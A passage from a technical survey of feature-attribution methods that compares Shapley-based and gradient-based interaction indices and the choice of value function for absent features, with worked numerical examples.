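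Every leading method therefore adds at least one further criterion. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2023) compares the main game-based indices. All of them satisfy linearity, symmetry and the null feature criterion, but they differ in whether they keep completeness and in which other criteria they satisfy.

### The recursive criterion

The oldest of these indices uses the joint effect of a group S when the features in another group T are already present:

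Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(T ∪ L), summed over all L ⊆ S.

For a pair this is v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T), which measures how much more feature j adds when feature i is there too. If T is empty, it is the dividend of S. The *Shapley interaction index* averages this quantity over the possible groups T. Owen proposed the average for pairs in 1972, and Grabisch and Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999. With s features in S, t in T and n in total, it is

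I(S) = Σ [t!(n − t − s)!/(n − s + 1)!] · Δ_S(T), summed over all T that contain no member of S.

The weights come from treating S as a single player who arrives in random order among the others, with T as the set of players already present.

Grabisch and Roubens replaced completeness with a *recursive criterion*. It requires the score of a pair {i, j} to equal feature i's score in the game where j is always present, minus i's score where j is always absent. Once the single features have their Shapley values, the criterion fixes the scores of all pairs, then of all triples, and so on. In the example, if feature 2 is always present, features 1 and 3 produce 12 together and nothing separately, so feature 1 scores 6. If feature 2 is always absent, feature 1 scores 0. The pair {1, 2} therefore scores 6, as do the other two pairs.

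However, the Shapley interaction index violates completeness. The single features keep their Shapley values of 4 each, which already account for all 12 points, and the pairs add another 18. The excess depends on how many features interact. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, consider a product of n features that outputs 1. The Shapley interaction index assigns 1/(n − 1) to each pair, so the pairs alone total n/2.

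They also object to its scores for majority voting. Suppose a model has three features and outputs 1 when at least two are present. A pair's joint effect is 1 if the third feature is absent and −1 if it is present, so the index averages these to 0 for every pair, although a majority requires a pair. The group of three gets −2. As the number of features grows, the sum of the index over all groups grows without limit and keeps changing sign, while the output being explained stays at 1.

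*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) restores completeness with *n-Shapley values*, where n is the order of the explanation. At order 2, each pair's score is its Shapley interaction index, and each single feature's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of the scores of the pairs it belongs to. In the example, each feature scores 4 − ½(6 + 6) = −2. The three features total −6 and the three pairs total 18, which makes 12. As the order increases, the explanations go from the Shapley values to the full list of dividends.

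These scores satisfy all four basic criteria, but the −2 is hard to interpret, since switching on a feature in this example never lowers the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues had considered the same subtraction and rejected it for this reason. For the model x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1x2x3, with every input equal to 1, they expect each single feature to score 1. The subtraction gives 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is above 6. (They print 1 − c/3, but those scores would not add up to the output of 3 + c.)

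### Sending large effects to the largest groups

Dhamdhere and colleagues brought back completeness and replaced the recursive criterion with *interaction distribution*. Under this criterion, when an effect needs all the features of a group, a smaller group inside it gets nothing unless it has exactly k features. When k is 2, a single feature's score is therefore only what that feature does alone, and the pairs receive all effects that involve three or more features.

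With this addition, the criteria single out the *Shapley–Taylor index*. Consider an effect of size 1 that needs all t members of a group. The null feature criterion gives 0 to every group that includes a feature from outside this one. If t is at most k, interaction distribution gives 0 to all the smaller groups, and completeness gives the whole effect to the group that produces it. If t is larger than k, only the C(t, k) subgroups of exactly k features remain, and symmetry gives each the same score, 1/C(t, k). Linearity extends these scores to every game. In the example, each of the three pairs gets 4 and each single feature gets 0.

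The index can also be written as an average over arrival orders. For order k, a group S of k features gets

(k/n) Σ Δ_S(T)/C(n − 1, t), summed over all T that contain no member of S.

In each order, the whole effect goes to the last k members of the interacting group to arrive. The pair {1, 2} gets all 12 points when feature 3 arrives first, which happens in a third of the orders.

The name Shapley–Taylor comes from a link to Taylor series. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p, and let g(p) be the expected value of the game. A Taylor expansion of g around p = 0 has terms for single features, pairs and so on. If the expansion stops before the terms of order k, its remainder at p = 1 is the sum of the Shapley–Taylor scores for the groups of size k. In the example, g(p) = 12p³. For k = 2, the first-order term is zero and the remainder is ∫₀¹ (1 − p)·72p dp = 12, which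 the three pairs share equally.

Gevaert and Saeys point out that interaction scores still satisfy completeness when some arrival orders are more likely than others, as random-order values do. They leave open whether the converse, which Weber proved for single-feature scores, also holds for interactions.

In the three-feature majority vote, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature 0, consistent with the fact that no feature can form a majority alone. Dhamdhere and colleagues also applied the index to trained models. In one film review, the interaction representing the negation in "won't be disappointed" made up 78% of the total change in a sentiment model's output. In a random forest that predicts house prices, most of the influential pairs had interaction scores opposite in sign to their members' individual scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to correlated features,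 which partly duplicate each other.

The criterion removes any information about larger groups from the scores of smaller ones. The house-price result depends on this, since each feature's score measures its effect with everything else replaced by an average value. The criterion also makes the top-order scores hard to interpret on their own. A score of 4 for the pair {1, 2} could come from an effect of the pair itself or from a third of a larger group's effect. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call methods that meet the criterion top-distributing, and suggest them for users looking for strong interactions of one particular size. In the example, such a user would still need to raise the order to 3 to find out that the whole 12 belongs to the group of three.

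### The best-fitting scores

Tsai and colleagues think that both the recursive criterion and interaction distribution are less natural than Shapley's criteria and serve mainly to force uniqueness. They start from the weighted fit that Lundberg and Lee used to connect the Shapley value with LIME. *Faith-Shap* extends the fit to interactions. It chooses scores φ_R for all groups R of up to k features to minimise

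Σ μ(S) · [v(S) − Σ φ_R]²,

where the outer sum runs over all groups S and the inner sum over the scored groups R inside S. The weights μ(S) are the ones that Lundberg and Lee derived. The empty group and the full group have infinite weight, which means that the scores must reproduce their values exactly.

With b = 4 − a in the running example, the scores predict a for a group of one feature and 2a + b = a + 4 for a group of two. The true value is 0 in both cases, and with three features both sizes have the same weight, so the fit minimises a² + (a + 4)². This gives a = −2 and b = 6, which are again the n-Shapley values. Their predictions are wrong by 2 for every group of one or two features, and the squared errors total 24. Shapley–Taylor's scores are exactly right for single features but predict 4 for each pair, so their squared errors total 48.

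Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values give different scores for a pure effect of four features. If the effect has size 1, Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.3 and each single feature −0.2, while n-Shapley values give 1/3 and −1/4. There are six pairs and four single features, so the scores add up to 1 under both methods.

| Features present | True value | Faith-Shap's prediction | n-Shapley prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
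| 1 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted squared error is 0.138 for Faith-Shap and 0.146 for n-Shapley values. The difference is small here, but it grows with the number of features in the effect. At order 2, Faith-Shap assigns each pair 6/(t(t + 1)) times an effect of t features, so the values of the pairs never sum to more than 3 times the effect. Under n-Shapley values they sum to t/2 times the effect, and the values of the single features cancel the excess.

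As with the path methods, this uniqueness theorem holds within a restricted class, since Tsai and colleagues consider only scores that come from a weighted fit of this kind. All such scores satisfy linearity. They satisfy symmetry if and only if the weights depend only on group size, and completeness if and only if the empty and full groups have infinite weight. The null feature criterion then fixes the remaining weights. If all the weights are finite, symmetry and the null feature criterion leave a family with two adjustable numbers. An extended form of 2-efficiency then selects equal weights, which give an interaction version of the Banzhaf value.

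Tsai and colleagues compare the indices on a task for 11 people. One person alone achieves nothing. A larger group achieves 1 per member, minus a penalty p for each pair, because two members may fail to cooperate. They argue that a good explanation should give each person about 1 and each pair about −p. With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair 0.1, so the pairs look helpful. With p = 0.2, the full group achieves 0 and Shapley–Taylor gives 0 to every person and every pair, although many smaller groups achieve well above 0. The n-Shapley values for p = 0.1 are 0.5 for each person and 0 for each pair, also far from Faith-Shap's.

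The example is persuasive if the scores should summarise how groups of all sizes perform. But a person alone does achieve nothing, and the Shapley–Taylor scores correctly reflect that. Faith-Shap also has the fault that Dhamdhere and colleagues found in the subtraction, since it gives −2 to features that can only raise the output. In the three-feature majority vote it gives each pair 0 and each single feature 1/3, because an additive function fits that game better than one in which only pairs count. So requiring a best fit is not obviously more natural than requiring interaction distribution. It suits someone who wants to predict the model's output for untried groups, but someone who wants to know what each feature does alone has little reason to accept it.

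### Applying a method to its own scores

A feature's score is a function of the input, so an attribution method can divide that score among the features. This gives interaction scores without a new rule for groups. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define *Recursive Shapley* at order 2 by applying the Shapley value twice. The part of feature i's score that goes to i becomes the score of the single feature. The pair's score is the part of i's score that goes to j plus the part of j's score that goes to i.

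In the example, each feature's Shapley value is a third of x1²x2x3, which is again a pure interaction of all three features. The second application divides each third into three equal parts, giving nine parts of 4/3. Each single feature gets one part, 4/3, and each pair gets two, 8/3. At order k, the method forms every sequence of k features from the interacting group, with repeats allowed, and gives each sequence an equal part. The score of a subset of the group is the total for the sequences that use exactly its members.

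*Integrated Hessians* does the same with IG. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced it for neural networks. They write Γ_ij for the part of feature i's score that IG gives to feature j. For two different features,

Γ_ij = (x_i − x'_i)(x_j − x'_j) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²F/∂x_i∂x_j (x' + αβ(x − x')) dα dβ,

with α and β both running from 0 to 1. The formula for Γ_ii has an extra term with the first derivative. For smooth models Γ_ij = Γ_ji, and the score of the pair is their sum.

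Its policy for monomials follows from IG's. IG gives feature i the share m_i/M of a monomial, where m_i is the feature's exponent and M is the sum of the exponents. The result is a multiple of the same monomial, so applying IG again multiplies it by another such fraction. A single feature therefore gets m_i²/M² of the monomial, and a pair gets 2m_i m_j/M². In the example, the exponents are 2, 1 and 1, so the single features get 3, 0.75 and 0.75, the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} get 3 each, and {2, 3} gets 1.5.

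### Half of a product goes to single features

For the product x1x2 at (1, 1), the same formula gives 1/4 to each single feature and 1/2 to the pair. It fails the baseline test because half of the effect goes to the single features, though neither has any effect by itself. Recursive Shapley divides the product the same way and also fails.

Raising the order doesn't fix the problem. In the running example, the group {1, 2, 3} gets its own score at order 3, but Recursive Shapley still gives it only 8/3 of the 12 points, and Integrated Hessians gives it only 2.25.

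*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) shows the fault in a small transformer trained to add and subtract integers. Integrated Hessians gave the minus sign a score of its own, although a minus sign is uninformative without the number that follows it. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this score to the second application of Integrated Gradients, which varies the feature being explained along with all the others.

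Defenders of Integrated Hessians can reply that Γ_ij measures something different. Janizek and colleagues interpret it as explaining the importance of feature i in terms of the value of feature j. In x1x2, feature 1's IG score is x1x2/2, which depends on x1 as much as on x2, so on this interpretation it is reasonable for half of the score to go to x1 itself. The method also satisfies what they call self-completeness, meaning that a feature that interacts with no others gets its full IG score as its single score.

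This defence justifies the numbers but not the names Janizek and colleagues give them. They call Γ_ii the main effect of feature i after subtracting its interactions with all other features. In x1x2, subtracting the whole interaction would leave 0. Self-completeness doesn't justify the name either, since it applies only to features that don't interact with others.

They also defend the method on practical grounds. It needs only derivatives, which a graphics processor computes quickly, while a rough approximation of the Shapley interaction index for 1,000 inputs with 500 features would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours. A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the method first replaces each ReLU with softplus. In a simulation with 20 interacting pairs, Integrated Hessians found the largest interactions faster than every rival except the slow approximation of the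 Shapley interaction index. It also helped to explain why one sentiment model handled "this movie was not bad" correctly and another didn't. The first had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the second had mostly negative interactions.

These uses depend on the signs and ranking of the pairs, which often survive the leak. In a sum of products x_i x_j, every pair loses exactly half of its effect, so the ranking stays the same. For a model with the values of an exclusive-or, x1 + x2 − 2x1x2, IG gives both features 0 at the input (1, 1), which hides that the two cancel out. Integrated Hessians detects the interaction but gives the pair −1, half of its effect of −2, and gives each feature 1/2. But the ranking can change when exponents differ. In x1x2 + 1.2x3³x4, with every input equal to 1, the second term has the larger effect, but Integrated Hessians gives 0.5 to {1, 2} and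 0.45 to {3, 4}.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's *augmented* Integrated Hessians keeps the effects of small groups of features out of other groups' scores. At order 2, it assigns the synergy function of each single feature or pair to that feature or pair, subtracts these functions from the model, and applies Integrated Hessians to the remainder. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn augment Recursive Shapley in the same way, and both augmented methods pass the baseline test.

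The running example has no effects of one or two features, so its scores don't change. Feature 1 still gets 3 points by itself, although it has no effect without the other two. Higher exponents make this more extreme. For x1^100·x2x3, augmented Integrated Hessians gives 96% of a three-feature effect to feature 1 alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recommend methods of this kind to users who want to emphasise interactions of every size up to k.

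### Sum of Powers

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also designed *Sum of Powers*, a top-distributing method that uses gradients. Like Shapley–Taylor, it assigns every effect of k or fewer features to the group of those features and distributes every larger effect among groups of exactly k. At order 2, it starts with each feature's IG score, then holds that feature at its input value and uses the Shapley value to divide the score among the other features. A pair's score is the sum of the part of each feature's IG score that was assigned to the other.

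In the example, IG gives the three features 6, 3 and 3. Each of these scores disappears if either of the other two features is absent, so the Shapley value splits it equally between them. Feature 1's score of 6 gives 3 to {1, 2} and 3 to {1, 3}. Feature 2's score gives 1.5 to {1, 2} and 1.5 to {2, 3}, and feature 3's score gives 1.5 to {1, 3} and 1.5 to {2, 3}. The totals are 4.5, 4.5 and 3. For a monomial in t features with t greater than k, a group of k features gets

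(sum of the group's exponents)/(M · C(t − 1, k − 1))

of the whole. For x1^100·x2x3 at order 2, the two pairs that include feature 1 get 49.5% each and {2, 3} gets 1%.

Sum of Powers satisfies interaction distribution, completeness, linearity and the null feature criterion, and relabelling the features only relabels its scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues used these criteria to single out Shapley–Taylor, but the criteria do so only among methods that depend solely on the game v. In the game for the example x1²x2x3, the three features are interchangeable, but swapping features 1 and 2 changes the model, so symmetry does not force equal scores when a method can depend on the model itself. The choice between Shapley–Taylor and Sum of Powers is therefore the same as the choice between the Shapley value and IG, but for interactions instead of single features.

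Sum of Powers therefore inherits IG's dependence on how the data are recorded. If the first input is recorded as its square, the example becomes a product of three inputs with exponents of 1. Sum of Powers then gives each pair 4, as Shapley–Taylor does, and Integrated Hessians gives the same scores as Recursive Shapley. Sum of Powers also shares Shapley–Taylor's weakness that a single feature's score doesn't reflect how that feature interacts with others.

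The policy itself mostly determines which of these methods is singled out. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Recursive Shapley is the only linear method with its policy for synergies. They claim the same for augmented Integrated Hessians and Sum of Powers, given each method's policy for monomials and the Taylor-series continuity condition. No complete method meets that condition, but the repair that works for IG also works here. At order 2, Sum of Powers needs a condition on the convergence of the models and their first derivatives, and Integrated Hessians needs one that also covers second derivatives. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest that another weighting of the exponents may be better than either method's.

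### How interaction scores refine single-feature scores

A user who already has Shapley values or IG scores may want interaction scores that break them down. Baniecki and colleagues call a method *hierarchically efficient* if each feature's first-order score equals its single score plus its share of its interaction scores. They prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all break down the Shapley value in this way, if each member of a pair gets half of the pair's score. In the example, feature 1's Shapley value is 4. Shapley–Taylor breaks it down as 0 + ½(4 + 4), and the other two as −2 + ½(6 + 6).

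This follows from the four basic criteria, though Baniecki and colleagues find it surprising. When an effect needs all t members of a group, and the score of every scored group is divided equally among its members, the t features get equal amounts by symmetry, and these add up to the whole effect by completeness. Each feature therefore gets 1/t of the effect, which is its Shapley share, and linearity extends the result to sums of such effects. The argument works at any order and for any method that meets the four criteria, including Recursive Shapley, so agreement with the Shapley value is no reason to prefer one of these methods to another. The Shapley interaction index doesn't agree with the Shapley value because it isn't complete. Under that index, feature 1 would get 4 + ½(6 + 6) = 10.

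IG scores are harder to break down, because splitting each pair's score equally between its features doesn't always work. For Sum of Powers, half the total score of feature 1's two pairs is 4.5, but feature 1's IG score is 6. The score of 4.5 for {1, 2} consists of 3 from feature 1's IG score and 1.5 from feature 2's, and the breakdown has to keep these parts separate. Equal halves do work for Integrated Hessians, since 3 + ½(3 + 3) = 6. They don't work for effects of two features in the augmented version, because it gives the whole of x1²x2 to the pair, and splitting that equally would not match IG's division into two thirds and one third.

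Baniecki and colleagues build a general method on these separate parts. To break down feature i's score, they hold feature i at its input value and treat the other features as players in a new game. The value of a group S is the score feature i gets when only i and the members of S are present. Feature j's Shapley value in this game is its *meta-attribution* to i, and the score i gets when it is alone is i's own part. By completeness, the parts add up to i's original score.

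Applying this procedure to IG gives the parts that Sum of Powers adds together, and applying it to the Shapley value gives two equal parts whose sum is the Shapley–Taylor score. Holding feature i fixed also prevents the leak. For the model x1 + x1x2², Integrated Hessians assigns 4/9 of the interaction to feature 2 alone, while the meta-attributions for IG assign all of it to the pair.

The procedure works with any first-order method that can run on inputs with some features masked, but that method's faults carry over. For example, the gradient-times-input scores for x1x2² add up to three times the output, and so do the resulting meta-attributions.

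Baniecki and colleagues placed four labelled photographs in a grid and tested whether explanations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, linked each word to the right photograph. When the text named four objects, three first-order methods did no better than chance, at 25%. Baniecki and colleagues' meta-attributions put between 84% and 90% of the interaction in the right place, compared with 79% and 86% for two existing interaction methods. First-order methods cannot link a particular word to a particular photograph, so the interaction methods are the fairer comparison, and the advantage over them is much smaller. The experiment doesn't test whether the parts of a score should be equal or unequal.

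The table gives each method's policy at order 2 for a pure effect of t ≥ 2 features. For gradient-based methods, the effect is a monomial whose exponents m_i sum to M.

| Method | Extra criterion | Share of each single feature | Share of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | Recursive criterion, instead of completeness | 1/t | 1/(t − 1) |
| n-Shapley values | Recursive index for pairs, with single scores adjusted to restore completeness | 1/t − 1/2 | 1/(t − 1) |
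| Shapley–Taylor | Interaction distribution | 0 | 2/(t(t − 1)) |
| Faith-Shap | Best weighted least-squares fit | −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) | 6/(t(t + 1)) |
| Recursive Shapley | Shapley value applied to its own scores | 1/t² | 2/t² |
| Integrated Hessians | IG applied to its own scores | m_i²/M² | 2m_i m_j/M² |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | The same, after effects of one or two features go to their own groups | 0 if t = 2, otherwise m_i²/M² | 1 if t = 2, otherwise 2m_i m_j/M² |
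| Sum of Powers | Interaction distribution, with shares that depend on exponents | 0 | (m_i + m_j)/((t − 1)M) |

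## The case that defining an absent feature matters more than the sharing rule

Every sharing rule needs a game v. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that building this game is the most important decision in feature attribution. On their account, a sharing rule only summarises the 2^n group values of v in n scores, and the familiar criteria constrain that summary but not how the group values are calculated, so "an allocation cannot correct a poorly chosen value function". Sarpong and Commey also call v the most consequential modelling choice in many uses of the Shapley value.

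### Three ways to make a feature absent

Suppose people in the lender's data who earn more also tend to owe more. To measure the effect of salary alone, the lender has to decide how to handle debt.

- The *baseline* value function sets debts to a fixed reference value: v(S) = F(x_S), as in the examples so far.
- The *marginal* value function draws the absent features from the data, ignoring the applicant's salary, and averages the output: v(S) = E[F(x_S, X_rest)].
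- The *conditional* value function averages only over cases that share the applicant's salary: v(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S].

With the last two, v(∅) is the model's average output, E[F(X)]. The lender subtracts it from every group value, so the scores add up to F(x) − E[F(X)].

Each choice has a drawback. A single baseline can be arbitrary. The marginal version runs the model on combinations that the data rarely or never contain, such as a very high salary with a student's debts. The conditional version avoids such combinations, but the lender has to estimate how debts vary at each salary, and the scores then reflect the data as well as the model.

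When the features are independent, the conditional and marginal versions are equal. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that in this case the baseline version also matches them if the model is linear in each feature separately and every baseline value is the feature's mean. For a fully linear model, the marginal version matches that baseline version even when the features are correlated.

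### One theorem, many methods

Sundararajan and Najmi list Shapley methods that handle absent features in very different ways, each "unique" for its own v. One retrains the model on every subset of the features. Another assumes that the features are uniform and independent, and a third draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution. A version for decision trees uses a distribution that the trees generate, according to Sundararajan and Najmi's email exchange with Scott Lundberg.

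Even small differences in sampling change the total to be shared among the features. Suppose two features are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model is x1x2. If we draw whole rows of data, the average output is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to share at the input (1, 1). If we draw the features separately, the average output is 1/4, which leaves 3/4.

The conditional version causes the most trouble. The obvious way to estimate it is to average the model's output over the rows of training data that match the input on S. But if each of the input's values occurs only once in the data, matching on any single feature leaves only the input's own row. The first feature added then gets the whole difference between the model's output for that input and its average output, so all features get equal scores regardless of the model.

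Sundararajan and Najmi applied the conditional version to a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of ten measurements, yet the other seven also received non-zero scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Averaging over patients with similar values, instead of exact matches, reduced the problem. But the scores then depended on how similar the patients had to be, and they found no clear way to choose that degree of similarity.

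Conditional scores can also fall when a feature's increase raises the output. Suppose the model is 100x1 + x2 and the cases (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. Raising x2 from 0 to 1 while x1 stays at 1 increases the output by 1, but feature 2's score falls from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because x2 is 0 only when x1 is 1 in these data, so x2 = 0 signals a high output.

### Correlation terms that the model does not contain

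Il Idrissi and colleagues show how the data enter the formula. Their model is F = x1 + x2 + x1x2, and both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If we know only x1, the expected value of the second feature is ρx1. Before we subtract the average output, the conditional value function is therefore

v(∅) = ρ,

v({1}) = x1 + ρx1 + ρx1²,

v({2}) = x2 + ρx2 + ρx2²,

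v({1, 2}) = x1 + x2 + x1x2.

Averaging feature 1's contributions over the two arrival orders gives

φ_1 = x1 + x1x2/2 + (ρ/2)(x1 + x1² − x2 − x2² − 1),

and feature 2's score is the same with x1 and x2 swapped. The first two terms come from the model. The rest come from the correlation, and would change if the lender used the same model on a population with a different correlation.

Here are the results of the three value functions at the input (2, 1) with ρ = 0.5.

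| Value function | Total to share | Dividend of feature 1 | Dividend of feature 2 | Joint dividend | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Marginal | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 and 1.75 |
| Conditional | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.75 and 0.75 |

Under the conditional version, x1 = 2 already leads us to expect x2 = 1, so learning x2 second adds nothing. Feature 2's score of 0.75 therefore comes entirely from the order in which we learn x2 first. Because the features now partly duplicate each other, their joint dividend is negative, even though the model multiplies them together. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's claim that methods share out the same list of interactions therefore holds only among methods that define absence the same way.

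Il Idrissi and colleagues prefer a different v. A conditional expectation is an orthogonal projection, which gives the function of the features in S that is closest to F on average. They replace it with an oblique projection, which projects F onto the same set of functions from a different angle and accounts for the dependence between features. For this model they report scores of x1 + x1x2/2 and x2 + x1x2/2, which don't contain ρ. These match the scores for a baseline of (0, 0) and add up to F instead of F − ρ.

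They call these scores arguably more faithful to the model's formula, which is fair if the user wants to know how the formula works. But someone who knows only that x1 = 2 should predict an output of 5, and the conditional version correctly gives that value. The correlation terms are a fault only if the scores are meant to describe the model alone.

### A score for a feature that the model ignores

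Their second example uses the model F = X1 + X2 and a third feature that has correlation ρ with X1. All three features are normal with variance 1, and the other pairs are independent. Here the scores divide the variance of the output instead of a single prediction. The value v(S) is the share of this variance that someone who knows the features in S can predict.

Feature 3 does not appear in the model, but it helps predict X1, so v({3}) = ρ²/2. When features are added in random order, feature 3 contributes ρ²/2 if it is added before feature 1, which happens half the time, and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value is ρ²/4. Feature 2 gets 1/2, and feature 1 gets the remaining 1/2 − ρ²/4.

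This doesn't violate the null feature criterion in the game form that Shapley's theorem uses, because feature 3 changes v whenever it arrives before feature 1. Only the model form would require a score of 0. Gevaert and Saeys illustrate the same gap for a single prediction with the model F = x1, two standard normal features with correlation ρ, and the input (0, 1). Knowing x2 = 1 raises the expected output from 0 to ρ, so the unused feature 2 gets ρ/2 and feature 1 gets −ρ/2. (They print −ρ/2 for feature 2, but that is feature 1's score.)

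Sundararajan and Najmi accept that the criteria still hold for a conditional v, but say that the criteria have no natural interpretation there. An auditor checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic could see a large score for it and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects more broadly that the game does not match the proposed uses of its solution, and advises against Shapley-value-based explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

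One of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples is less convincing. They report that conditional scores violate linearity, using data that contain the input (5, 5) with a tiny probability and otherwise (1, 1) or (1, 2) equally often. When each function's own variable is the only player, x2² gives feature 2 a score of 22.5 and x1 gives it 0, but the sum x2² + x1 gives it only 13.25. The scores don't add up because the sum has two players instead of one. If both features are players throughout, feature 2 gets 11.25 from x2² and 2 from x1, which add up to 13.25.

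A different sharing rule can also give the unused feature a score of 0. *Proportional marginal effects*, which Herin and colleagues introduced in 2024, use the dual game w(S), which is the amount of v(N) lost when the features in S are removed.

| Group | v | w |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1/2 | (1 − ρ²)/2 |
| {2} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {3} | ρ²/2 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 − ρ²/2 |
| {1, 3} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {2, 3} | (1 + ρ²)/2 | 1/2 |
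| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 |

Switching to the dual game w is not enough, because every feature has the same Shapley value in w as in v. The proportional rule divides gains in proportion to what the features achieve in w, rather than equally. Feature 3 achieves 0 alone and gets 0. Features 1 and 2 each achieve 1/2 together with feature 3, so they get 1/2 each. Because the proportions depend on the game, the rule is not linear.

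This result counts against the view that attributions depend mostly on v. Both rules start from the same v, so only the sharing rule determines whether the unused feature gets credit. Changing v would also remove that credit. Under a marginal version of the same game, knowing x3 alone predicts nothing, so feature 3 is a null player and its Shapley value is 0.

### Criteria stated on the model

If the usual criteria don't restrict v, one remedy is to state criteria for the model instead. Gevaert and Saeys do this within a framework that covers any method whose scores are fixed weighted sums of what remains after removing groups of features. These methods differ in which *behaviour* of the model they explain, how they *remove* features, and how they weight, or *aggregate*, the results.

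Two methods with the same sharing rule can measure different things. Like occlusion, leave-one-covariate-out removes one feature at a time, but it retrains the model without the feature and records the change in average loss. It therefore measures how useful the feature is to a learning algorithm. A feature that changes one model's output a lot may hardly improve that model's accuracy.

Gevaert and Saeys prove that every method of this kind is a value or interaction index for some game, possibly with a constant added to the game. This includes methods designed without game theory in mind, such as occlusion and LIME on tabular data. The result also explains why the game criteria don't single out one method. Once a method's weights meet these criteria, its user can freely change the behaviour and the removal rule without violating them.

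They also show that every way of writing a function as a sum of terms, one for each group of features, corresponds to some removal rule. Removal by a baseline gives the synergy functions. Other removal rules give other terms, some of which describe interactions that the function doesn't have. For example, if two features are always equal and the model is x1, conditional removal gives x1 for the first feature, x2 for the second and −x1 for their interaction, even though the model uses only one feature. They call a decomposition *minimal* if it avoids such interactions. A linear decomposition is minimal exactly when removing a feature that a function doesn't use never changes the function.

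The *functional null* criterion requires a score of zero for any feature that the model doesn't use. The Shapley value meets it with baseline or marginal removal, but not with conditional removal. *Functional symmetry* is harder to meet because it requires equal scores whenever interchangeable features have equal values at the input, even if their baselines differ. For x1 + x2 at (2, 2) with baseline (0, 1), the scores are 2 and 1, so baseline removal fails the criterion. Marginal removal also fails if the two features have different averages.

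So criteria can restrict the value function v, provided they refer to the model. But Gevaert and Saeys present theirs as descriptions of how a method behaves, not as requirements. Some users may want a feature to get credit because it is correlated with one the model uses. Gevaert and Saeys also don't prove that their criteria single out a value function. Their framework leaves out Integrated Gradients, which doesn't work by removing features, and doesn't always cover LIME on images, because the number of image segments varies from case to case.

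### Two axes

Fumagalli and colleagues organise much of the same territory with *functional ANOVA*, a statistical technique that splits a function into an effect for each group of features. Let F_S be the model after the features outside S have been averaged out or set to a baseline. The effect of S is

f_S = F_S − Σ f_T, summed over all T ⊂ S, T ≠ S.

The value of f_S at the input is the dividend of S in the corresponding game. When absent features are set to a baseline, the effects f_S are Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's synergy functions. If the model equals its Taylor series around that baseline, they are also the sums of Taylor terms that Deng and colleagues use.

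In this framework, methods differ in two ways. The first is how much the feature distribution influences the scores. This influence increases from baseline to marginal to conditional methods. The second is how much of the higher-order effects a score includes. For the model x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 with independent features of mean 0, feature 1's *pure* effect is x1. Its *partial* effect, the Shapley value, adds half of x1x2 and a third of x1x2x3, and its *full* effect adds all of both terms. Occluding one feature measures its full effect using a baseline.

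A different choice on the second axis can reverse the sign of a feature's effect even when v stays the same. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The pure effect of "but" was negative, while its partial and full effects were positive because it interacted positively with "bad" and "enjoyable".

How a method defines an absent feature matters most when features are strongly correlated. In a simulation with four features, one of which is not in the true formula, all four had equally high conditional pure effects when the correlation was 0.9. Their conditional full effects were small because the other three features could stand in for whichever one was missing. The baseline scores did not change with the correlation.

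The framework also covers global explanations, which describe a model's variance or performance across the data. The dividends of the variance game are the variances of the separate effects, plus covariances between effects when the features are dependent. In a model of Californian house prices, a district's median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions but a strong full effect, mainly because it interacted with location.

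Practitioners can choose a method by answering four questions, two of which correspond to the axes. The other two are whether the explanation concerns one prediction or the whole model, and whether it should score single features, joint influence or interactions. The framework doesn't include counterfactual explanations and only partly covers LIME. Its second axis also can't fully describe Integrated Gradients (IG), because IG treats x1²x2 and x1x2² differently even though both are pure effects of the same two features.

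### Fourteen methods as Taylor terms

Deng and colleagues can represent that difference because they work with the individual terms of a Taylor series. Their system also includes methods that average over several baselines, such as Expected Gradients, which averages IG scores. Two other methods, LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor, pass scores back through a network. They depart further from the usual criteria because they can give a feature some credit for an interaction it plays no role in.

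Their account covers gradient methods that removal-based frameworks omit, but it needs a smooth model with a suitable series, so they approximate a ReLU network with softplus.

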